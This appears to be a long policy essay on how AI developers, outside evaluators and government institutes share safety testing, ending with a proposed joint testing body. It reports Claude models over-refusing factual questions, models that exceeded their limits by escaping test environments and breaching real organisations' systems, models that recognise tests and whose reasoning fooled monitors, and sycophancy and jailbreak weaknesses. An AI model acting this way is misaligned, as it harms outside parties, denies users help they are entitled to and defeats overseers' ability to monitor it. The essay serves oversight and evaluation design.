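Anthropic put the models in simulated high-stakes situations, often over long conversations, to look for behaviour that ordinary pre-release testing might miss. VentureBeat reported that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, generally did well, and that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse and were more willing than the Claude models to help with dangerous requests. Every model except o3 was sometimes sycophantic, agreeing with users when it shouldn't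 have.

OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user's message conflicted with them. The models were less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On some factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time, which reduced their wrong answers but made them less useful. OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

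A developer's tests may favour its own models, because it has probably trained them to avoid the failures it knows how to look for. Anthropic's finding in favour of OpenAI's o3 is therefore more credible than a similar finding in favour of Claude would be. But both companies tested only public models, so each learned little about the models the other was using internally.

Each company chose its own questions, ran the tests and wrote its own report. Anthropic saw an advantage in comparing approaches, since designing test scenarios involves too many choices for one team to explore. The disadvantage is that sharing questions reveals them to a rival developer, and few organisations are better placed to train a model on them.

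Each company also depended on the other's permission. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying the team had broken a ban on using Claude to build competing products. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, told TechCrunch that this had nothing to do with the joint exercise, but it showed how easily a developer can cut off a rival's access.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, offers a more regular way to share results. In March 2025 it announced that all its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to misuse or break into them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Competition law limits what rivals may tell each other, but warnings of this kind are easier to justify than, for example, discussions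 of prices.

Each member decides what to share from its own work, and the agreement doesn't involve joint testing. An incident report that one company would have kept to itself becomes a club good when shared, available to all six members but not to outsiders. If one company discovers a way of phrasing requests that gets around its model's safeguards, a private warning lets the others fix any similar weakness in their models before criminals learn of it. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it also means that outsiders can't tell how much the members share or whether they hold back their worst failures.

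### METR's pilot with four companies

In early 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which an outsider chose the questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot, which covered the AI agents that the companies were using internally. METR assessed each company as a whole instead of a single model, so that it could repeat the exercise at regular intervals without waiting for a model release.

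Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). The companies also supplied private information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR ran its own tests on the internal models and on public ones. It also drew on published documents and on a separate red-teaming exercise that an Anthropic employee had initiated inside the company.

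METR then prepared a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR used the approved material to write one public report about all four companies. It sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

None of the companies could veto the public report. This was an improvement on some earlier arrangements, under which METR needed a company's approval before publishing an evaluation. Still, METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability", and it openly explained why.

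Any company could redact or anonymise non-public information about itself. METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it called this judgement subjective. Companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark every removal.

A company could also withdraw for any reason before approving the release of any of its information, and METR would not tell the public. METR has not reported any such withdrawal, but under these terms readers could not expect it to.

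A truthful report can mislead readers if companies withdraw without public notice. Suppose eight companies join a similar assessment, and four of them monitor their agents badly. Two of those four read their private reports and leave. The public report then covers six companies, two of which monitor their agents badly, so readers conclude that the problem affects a third of companies when the true figure is half. The evaluator could reduce this error by publishing how many companies left, even without naming them.

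METR also wrote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected the terms it offered and how hard it argued over redactions. In some cases it held back an unflattering claim because the claim was neither "solidly defensible" nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety.

Leaving out claims one can't defend is ordinary good practice, but an evaluator who hopes to return next year has a reason to decide borderline claims in the company's favour. Avoiding comparisons between companies also withholds information that a regulator or customer might well want, such as which company monitors its agents worst, and it denies public credit to a company that monitors them well.

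METR stood by its conclusions despite these limits. It wanted later assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the evaluator and to the public. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Most outside testing before the autumn of 2026 was narrower than METR's pilot. A company typically gave an evaluator an early version of a model to test before release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4. For GPT-5 it coordinated outside assessments of areas such as deception, cyberattacks and the ability to work alone on long tasks. The outside teams applied their own methods, but they depended on OpenAI for the model.

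Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes what such tests can miss. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the model could do serious damage in that time. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Apollo argued that testing a finished model could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. It wants embedded evaluators to have access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo does this kind of work and would gain if companies agreed, but that does not weaken its point about timing.

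In September 2026, after details of that attack alarmed people in the field, Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised the same, with "employee-like access". Both companies also signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with outside auditors or evaluators.

Under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. METR will publish its risk assessments. Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic cannot veto them but can require narrow redactions of sensitive information. Anthropic compared the METR team to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners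 work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company is working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as outside evaluators, in addition to METR, and was in early talks with several other organisations.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, each with its own subject. The table compares them with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

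| Evaluator | What it assesses | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, and employees' remarks need confirmation |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
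| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, and later OpenAI's monitoring | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

Whoever sets the scope of an assessment controls much of what it can find. In September, OpenAI published the four areas it wanted outsiders to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). The principles included time to fix problems before publication. Computer security researchers commonly give companies such time, so the request is not suspicious in itself, but a long delay could leave users exposed to a problem they don't know about. Evaluators have some freedom within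 the agreed scope. METR, for example, can set its own priorities for the training run it is studying.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of one agreement. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read selected tests and a large number of past transcripts. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

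The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, because a company's newest models are often internal and the case for embedding evaluators rests largely on risks that arise before release. If Transluce found that an unreleased model had learned to deceive OpenAI's tests, it could not tell the public, but it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full, unredacted findings. That is better than leaving the matter to the managers whose work Transluce is assessing, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance.

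Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months, under an agreement that includes rules on publishing what OpenAI employees tell them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. If an engineer mentioned that a team had turned off a monitor for a week, Apollo could publish this only after OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, perhaps from the monitor's records. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours but lets it keep some true statements out of the report.

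OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain the conditions it worked under. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot. In METR's spring pilot, by contrast, readers learned of a redaction only if METR thought the redaction was very important.

These agreements are short-term, so a company that dislikes an evaluator can choose not to renew. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

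### Have the companies kept their promises?

Critics of OpenAI's programme mainly object that it is much narrower than the one Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who observed that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees. Von Arx argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company has not approved in advance, and none of the evaluators can read employees' Slack messages.

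OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that evaluators have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

The evaluators' descriptions support the critics on whether OpenAI kept its promise. Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo announced "scoped rules of access", and on 4 December EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that these limits might keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment.

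OpenAI does have legitimate reasons for caution. METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, and an evaluator who reads one company's internal messages and then visits its main rival could accidentally reveal a valuable secret. Limits on access reduce this risk. But evaluators who work at several companies are among the few people who can tell whether a practice is normal or unusually careless, so it would be a loss if companies insisted on separate evaluators.

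Financial ties between evaluators and AI developers raise another doubt about independence. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Anthropic pays Accenture, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. The two companies have also had a partnership since December 2025 to help other companies adopt Claude.

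A month after announcing the evaluation partnership, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture has many other clients, so one contract need not make it dependent, but its commercial interest in Claude's success is still a conflict of interest. As Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

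According to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role at OpenAI to contract work. Goodfire's findings could still make OpenAI's training safer, but the public would have less reason to treat them as an independent check.

### What access has produced

Access can change an evaluator's conclusions, as a METR review from October shows. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. They relied on Anthropic's internal risk report and called their review relatively lightweight. They did not have employee-like access because the review began before the October announcement.

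Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

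Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it, which gave it more power than any company had over METR's public report in the spring. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. Reviewers may still soften their wording in advance to avoid a dispute with a company that holds a veto, but these reviewers were critical enough that they seem to have resisted that pressure.

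In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more non-public information. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, this time from using AI to speed up AI research. But it thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material.

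A company can also revise its claims while an evaluator is reviewing them. When Anthropic did this with its February risk report, METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see what METR had thought before the changes.

Readers of both the October and November reviews have to trust METR, because nobody outside can see all of the evidence. EconoTimes reports that when Anthropic gave METR access, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, thought evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests mattered too. Hugging Face has an interest in the subject, since it was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. But the criticism is sound, because being able to collect evidence doesn't guarantee that the evidence will be good.

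As with the Fraser River salmon, careful counting cannot show which of two rival hypotheses is right if both predict the same result. An evaluator could spend four months inside a company and learn little about its monitoring if the records would look the same whether agents had behaved well or had hidden their misbehaviour. A better test might be to have an agent deliberately misbehave in a safe setting and see whether the monitor raises an alarm. Another evaluator could repeat that test, which would reduce the need to trust the first evaluator.

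### Standards for evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025 that sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. According to a summary by Adan and colleagues, evaluators should at least be able to ask the model any question, and ideally also examine its internal workings. They need enough time for a thorough assessment and enough computing power to explore unexpected results and repeat tests. They should also control the scope, the methods and how they present the findings.

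Transluce plans to document its pilot against AEF-1, so readers will be able to see which of these conditions OpenAI met. That would help them tell, for example, whether a model passed a week of open-ended testing or answered a fixed list of questions in an afternoon.

AEF-1 is less useful to an organisation that can't get access. Adan and colleagues point out that the standard presupposes an evaluator with enough access to assess, and that most of the organisations that drafted it already had the necessary resources. It is also not an agreed standard for embedded work. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that none exists, although an evaluator could start from AEF-1's conditions.

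### Governments testing together

Control over testing is uneven among governments too. The network of government AI safety institutes has published three joint exercises: a pilot in November 2024, tests of languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and tests of AI agents in July 2025. Adan and colleagues recorded the role of each of ten institutes in each exercise, which gave 29 records because the United States did not take part in the last one.

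The study distinguishes two kinds of control. Design authority is the power to decide what a test covers and how to score it. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, money and model access that the test needs. A country can have some design authority but no infrastructure authority, for example if it writes good questions but has to rely on others to run them.

| Institute | Documented role | Ran models? |
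|---|---|---|
| Lead institutes, such as Singapore and the UK in July 2025 | Led the exercises and built the analysis tools | Yes, in every exercise they led |
| Australia | Ran independent tests | Yes, in both 2025 exercises |
| France, South Korea and the EU AI Office | Ran tests or variations on them | Yes, in July 2025 |
| Kenya | Wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and worked on Kiswahili | None documented |
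| Canada | Translated, annotated and analysed Cantonese and Farsi, and helped analyse the cybersecurity tests | None documented |

Kenya's part in the design grew between the two 2025 exercises. In July it was one of only two non-lead institutes to contribute new tasks, which added to the evaluation risks that mattered in its region. But a lead institute ran those tasks, and the participants scored and analysed them within the leads' framework. Four non-lead institutes contributed substantially to the design, and Kenya was the only one with no record of running a model.

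Canada is much richer than Kenya but held a similar position, so national income does not fully explain how the work was divided. Each institute may have done what it was best at. A joint exercise would waste effort if every member built the same platform, and expertise in Kiswahili is at least as hard to replace as computing power.

Specialisation can still leave errors undiscovered. In July 2025, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The network had no Indian member, and Kenya, the member best able to notice mistakes in Kiswahili, did not control the scoring tools and had little power to change them. The records are not enough to show that this arrangement caused the errors.

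Publication was fairer in that Kenyan staff are credited as co-authors of both 2025 reports. But Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to run its tasks again or to keep using the tools. A co-author who doubts a result can object before publication but may be unable to check whether it holds for the next model.

### What the African projects had in common

The same study examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. In four of them, outsiders controlled the infrastructure and most or all of the design. Africans contributed work such as translation, data or medical images to three of these four, and had no documented role in the other. In another five projects, the designers were African but did not control the means to run or continue their tests. In the remaining three, African teams led the design and held at least part of the infrastructure, but lacked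 the resources to expand.

Computing power was not always the obstacle to local control. A Spanish-led study of ultrasound scans from five African countries ran on one consumer-grade graphics chip. African hospitals supplied the scans, but no African author had a documented role in the design or analysis. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, controlled its own speech recognition test, using a grant that paid for about 20 hours on more powerful chips.

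Continuity of support was a more general problem. IrokoBench, a set of tests in African languages, relied on five short-term sources of computing support, each requiring a separate application. It was one of five projects that measured models' capabilities. None of these projects had a record of access to models before release, so their findings came too late to influence release decisions.

Projects that controlled only the design gained at most partial independence. Only Sunbird and SAfriSenti, a South African project on detecting sentiment in text, reached a high level of independence, and both also controlled their infrastructure. Adan and colleagues conclude that giving people more access under the same terms can keep them dependent, and that joint exercises should let every participant use the models directly and lead some part of the work.

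The pattern is partly true by definition. The researchers count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so a team without infrastructure could hardly score well. They also treat a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control, because the donor can't withdraw it at will during the funded period, but treat free computing credits from a company as only partly under its control. This helps to explain why Sunbird scored higher than Lelapa AI, a South African company that used free credits from Microsoft. The distinction is reasonable for a single project, but both kinds of support eventually run out.

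The study relies on public documents, and the twelve projects are not a representative sample. Two of them reviewed or criticised other people's evaluations and ran no models. Two of the joint exercises are also counted as African cases because Kenya took part, so the two halves of the study are not fully independent evidence. Three researchers classified each project separately and settled disagreements by discussion, but did not report how often they disagreed.

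The biggest gap is in what is known about the joint exercises. The report on the 2024 pilot names only its three leaders, so the roles of the other seven members are unknown. In the later exercises, work listed as "not documented" may still have been done. The documents also do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models but could not, or agreed to do other work. Adan and colleagues plan to interview participants about how they divided the tasks.

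## What would the principles change in shared AI testing?

The twelve principles would mainly change who makes decisions about testing. Developers now make many of them alone, and nobody counts how often the whole industry has used a set of secret questions. A testing body based on the ecosystem approach would make some of these decisions jointly and later check whether they worked.

### Earlier proposals

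Several researchers have already applied ideas from environmental governance to AI. In *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, Reuel and Undheim (2024) borrow adaptive governance from environmental scholars, who developed it after more rigid regimes had failed to protect ecosystems. The paper describes traditional AI governance as slow and static, with few actors, and adaptive governance as fast and dynamic, with many.

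One of their examples is the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. More efficient training could make this figure meaningless, so Reuel and Undheim wanted criteria for revisiting it. The Act lets the European Commission amend the figure as technology changes but sets no measurable trigger for doing so. Kolt and colleagues found the same gap in other frameworks but don't consider it entirely a fault, because very detailed rules can't anticipate every case.

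Speed and wide participation can also conflict. A council of thirty groups can't easily replace a leaked test within a week, so a testing body would need to identify which decisions can't wait for a meeting.

*From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) outlines most of an adaptive cycle for AI policy: monitoring, explicit criteria for updating beliefs, procedures for revision, and automatic triggers for review. It applies these steps to policies in general rather than to test sets.

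Garrido-Merchán's taxonomy combines five layers of AI, including knowledge and evaluation, with eight principles that Elinor Ostrom found in long-lasting commons, such as clear boundaries, monitoring, and penalties that fit the offence. By this standard, a benchmark is a governed commons if it has clear rules for contributors, accountable maintainers and a way to retire contaminated items. A benchmark that its makers publish once and never maintain is open to everyone but ungoverned, and it degrades. Garrido-Merchán considers the evaluation layer strong on contributions but weak on penalties, because its communities can do little about free-riders except exclude them.

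Ostrom's principles rest on firmer evidence than the CBD's, because she derived them by comparing commons that lasted with others that failed, while governments negotiated the CBD's list. But the CBD's principles deal more directly with effects on neighbouring systems and with limits that nobody can yet measure, and both matter for AI testing.

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised* (2020) draws lessons for AI from the history of international regimes. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* considers a framework convention on AI, which, like the CBD, would begin with general duties and add details in later protocols. *Principles on Artificial Intelligence for Biodiversity Conservation* (2022) cites the CBD, but it concerns the use of AI in conservation.

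Nobody appears to have proposed the CBD's ecosystem approach as a model for AI evaluation, so the design below is untested as a whole. Many of its parts, however, are already in use or have supporters.

### A testing body for five developers

Suppose five frontier developers set up a joint testing body. It owns a reserve of secret test items, sets rules for the environments where evaluators run shared tests, and employs a small permanent staff. The developers still test their own models, and outside evaluators run most of the shared tests.

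The table lists the main design choices. Those marked "New" do not appear in any of the arrangements or proposals described so far, though others may have thought of them.

| Principles | Design choice | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A council on which developers are a minority chooses which risks to test for | New |
| 1 | Outside evaluators choose the methods | Already practised |
| 2, 7 | Developers test alone during training, and outsiders run further tests around a release | Already practised |
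| 2, 7 | Findings lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold | Proposed |
| 2, 7 | The five developers agree in writing which decisions they must take together | New |
| 3 | Testers check that an environment is sealed before each test | Already practised |
| 3 | A fault in a shared environment stops all five developers' tests there | New |
| 4 | Developers pay into a pool instead of paying their own evaluators | Proposed |
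| 4 | Each developer pays for the wear it causes | New |
| 5, 6 | Live test items stay secret | Already practised |
| 5, 6 | One limit covers all five developers' use of a test set | New |
| 8, 9 | Maintainers retire contaminated items | Proposed |
| 8, 9 | The council sets the threshold for retiring a set in advance | New |
| 10 | Some items are public for practice and others are secret | Already practised |
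| 11 | Experts from other fields help identify risks | Already practised |
| 12 | A wide range of affected groups takes part | Proposed |

### Who sets the aims, and who runs the tests

Experts can find out whether a model can help someone attack a hospital's computers, but under Principle 1, society chooses how much of that ability a public model should have. The body's council would make such choices once a year, deciding which harms to test for, which are most urgent, and how much error to accept in the results. If developers held five of the council's fifteen seats, they could explain what is feasible but couldn't outvote everyone else.

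Outside evaluators would then choose the methods, as METR did in its pilot with four companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* likewise recommends that auditors define their own criteria instead of just validating the approach a company chose.

Competitors might easily agree on some aims. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Singapore Consensus* that it may be in developers' own interest to share carefully defined risk thresholds, even with rivals. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards.

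Under Principle 2, a decision belongs at the lowest appropriate level, and the CBD's rule on common property helps identify it. If a developer checks a half-trained model for a known fault, nobody else is affected, and a central body would only slow the work. If the developer runs secret test items on its own servers, the items may become less useful to the other four developers, so all five need a say.

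People outside both the companies and the central staff should run some tests. In the new body, anyone who writes a regional test, as Kenya's institute did, would also have the right to run it and to rerun it on later models. The central staff would set common conditions for any scores that the public will compare, since differences in setup can substantially change a score.

Principle 7 also covers timing. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends periodic reviews for things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, extra reviews after a new release or serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring for things that change quickly. It also recommends that each finding state its assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. For example, evaluators might conclude that a model can't carry out a certain attack, assuming it has no web browser. That finding would expire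 once the developer gave the model a browser.

### Limits on secret test items

Under Principle 5, a testing body would try to conserve its ability to produce valid tests. Even if it kept every question secure, it could fail if its best question writers left for other jobs. It would need to keep its writers and reviewers, record how they made each question, and vary the questions enough that seeing one reveals little about the rest.

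Principle 6 calls for a limit on use. Suppose the body keeps its items in sets of 400 and counts every run in which a set goes to a developer's servers. It allows a total of 20 runs per set across all five developers. Nobody knows whether 20 is right, so the limit is provisional.

The body has to set a limit before it sees signs of damage, because they may appear too late. If a developer saves the questions from a test and trains a model on them, scores will look normal until it releases that model. By then, other developers may have used the same questions many times.

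*The Benchmark Ceiling* recommends keeping test items secret while they are in use, as the ARC Prize Foundation already does. Song and colleagues also want evaluators to keep test resources secure and maintained, so that developers can't game them as easily. The testing body would also count everyone's combined use, because five developers can each use a test set sparingly and still overuse it between them.

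Principle 10, on balancing conservation and use, would lead the body to divide its test items into three groups. The first would be public, and developers could practise on it as often as they liked. The second would be used for joint tests, and the third would stay sealed until the body needed it. This is closer to ARC Prize's arrangement than to a simple choice between open and secret tests.

### Who pays

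Suppose each item costs $5,000 to write and check, so a new set of 400 items costs $2 million. If a set lasts for 20 runs, each run uses up $100,000 of its value. When the five developers split the bill equally, a developer that requests an extra run pays $20,000, and its four competitors pay the other $80,000. Under Principle 4, the developer would pay the full $100,000. A developer that used eight runs in a year would owe $800,000, and one that used two would owe $200,000.

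The charge could encourage developers to test less to save money, so the body would require at least one joint run before each major release. Developers could still save money by cutting repeat runs.

Developers would also pay for any extra testing their own models require. For instance, if a model crosses the council's threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities, evaluators have to examine its safeguards more closely. Its developer would pay for that work, so that companies with less dangerous models would not subsidise it.

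In AI testing, the clause on reducing market distortions would apply to companies that choose and pay their own evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for standard terms to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and for urgent work on other ways to pay them. In the five-developer design, companies pay the body, which assigns the evaluators.

Public funding would also have a role. *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues for sustained public or quasi-public investment in evaluation. Governments could reasonably fund open testing software and published methods, because anyone can use these without making them less useful to others. It is harder to justify asking taxpayers to replace secret test items that a few companies have used up.

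### When a test harms its neighbours

Safety tests can harm outsiders. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar events. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes the three it found. Claude models had reached the internet from or through a test environment belonging to Irregular, an outside evaluator, and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

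The exercises asked the models to break into fictional targets. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither had noticed the problem. The models also ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its public versions. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) points out that OpenAI's case was similar in this respect, and that removing safeguards lets researchers measure what the underlying model can do.

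The two organisations that Anthropic initially reached had not detected anything. In one incident, a model trying to complete its task published harmful software online, and the software ran on 15 real systems before the site removed it.

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. After a more thorough analysis, it concluded that the models had also tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. It found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

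Under Principle 3, the people running a test should consider its effects on neighbouring systems, which here means everything the model could reach online. Anthropic has already adopted much of what this requires. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it reported that it had paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new practices. It asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow them:

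- Seal the environment off from the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Tell the model explicitly what it may and may not do.
- Confirm that the task has a solution, because a model facing an impossible task may look for one elsewhere.
- Monitor the model in real time, and stop the run if it goes out of bounds.

By October, Anthropic had also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This makes tests safer but less realistic. UK AISI had deliberately given a Claude model internet access in one of its tests, and the model took unauthorised actions online. The testing body would therefore keep environments sealed unless it approved an exception for a particular test.

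If five developers shared a faulty environment, the fault could affect all of their tests, though a single repair would also fix it for everyone. The same evaluator had built all four of the exercises that went wrong at Anthropic. Because of this risk, the body would have two further rules. A member of its own staff would inspect each shared environment, because a developer and an evaluator can each assume that the other has closed the connection. If anyone found a fault, all five developers would stop using that environment until the body's staff had checked the repair.

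Testing also needs more than one kind of monitor. Anthropic found that monitors relying on a model's written reasoning would have missed the most worrying incident, because that reasoning repeatedly described the model's surroundings as simulated. A second monitor that looked only at network traffic would not have depended on the model's reasoning.

### Outside knowledge and affected groups

The organisations whose systems the models entered had no say in how the tests were run. Principle 12 would give such organisations a role, and Principle 11 would put their knowledge to use.

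Developers already consult outsiders. Anthropic lists UK AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and METR among its outside evaluators, and uses feedback from subject experts to identify risks. But a company can decide privately whether to follow the advice it gets. The testing body would publish the reasons and assumptions behind each year's choice of tests, and respond to objections.

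Evaluators might regard a type of cyberattack as minor because a software update prevents it. A hospital's security manager might know that some of the hospital's scanners can't take the update, so the attack could delay surgery. The council could give that attack higher priority. The manager would not need to see any test items, so the body could consult widely about its aims while showing the items to very few people.

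To avoid asking the same people too often, the body would start with incident reports that hospitals, banks and other organisations had already written, and hold one main consultation a year. It would pay the expenses of small organisations that couldn't otherwise attend. For technical work that needs several kinds of expertise, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors form consortia.

### One cycle of the test reserve

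Under Principles 8 and 9, the body would plan for the long term and expect its tests to become less useful. Its limit of 20 runs per set rests on an assumption, which it can check through adaptive management.

At the start of the cycle, the body has 800 scenarios that test whether a model stays within its instructions. It randomly splits them into sets A and B, with 400 in each, so that any difference in difficulty is due to chance. The five developers use set A for 20 runs over a year, while set B stays sealed.

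The body then tests one developer's newest model on both sets. The model handles 82 percent of the used scenarios safely (328 of 400), but only 70 percent of the fresh ones (280 of 400).

The standard error shows how much the gap would typically vary by chance:

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 400 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 400) ≈ 0.03, or 3 percentage points

The 12-point gap is about four standard errors. If the model were equally good at both sets, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 comparisons. This assumes the scenarios are independent. If many were variations on the same few situations, the true standard error would be larger.

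To find the cause, the staff run set B on the other four developers' models. They also use the body's own computers to run both sets on an older open-weight model. That model finished training before anyone wrote the scenarios, so it can't have learned them.

| Possible cause | Gap for the first model | Gap for the other four | Gap for the older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer's model has become familiar with set A | Large | Near zero | Near zero |
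| Set A has leaked widely | Large | Large | Near zero |
| Set B is harder | Large | Large | Large |

If only the first model shows a large gap, the other developers' scores are probably still sound. But nobody can compare them fairly with the first developer's, so the body retires set A for all five. Comparing the two sets could still miss a model that recognises every scenario as a test, because it might behave well on both and show no gap.

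**Who decides.** The council has agreed in advance to retire a set if the gap is at least 5 points and at least three standard errors. Requiring three standard errors instead of two reduces the share of cycles with at least one false alarm due to chance from about 11 percent to under 1 percent, assuming five independent comparisons per cycle. The staff run the comparison, and three reviewers with no financial ties to the developers confirm it. The developer has two weeks to point out factual errors but can't veto the decision.

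The reviewers can retire set A without knowing how the model became familiar with it. Kolt and colleagues argue that acting early on limited information can prevent harm that acting later with better information cannot. Waiting would let developers release models based on a misleading test.

The charges for 20 runs have already covered the $2 million cost of a replacement set. If the gap had appeared after eight runs, the charges would have raised $800,000. A developer that had trained on the set, even by accident, would owe the remaining $1.2 million. If nobody could trace the cause, all five would share the cost.

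For every run, the body's staff log the date, the model version, the settings and everyone who received the items. They also record both scores, the standard error, the rule in force, any objections and the final decision. They publish all of this except the live items and any details that would compromise security. They add a warning to the developer's earlier results on set A, since those scores may also be too high. Before the body releases the retired scenarios, independent reviewers check whether set A would reveal anything about set B.

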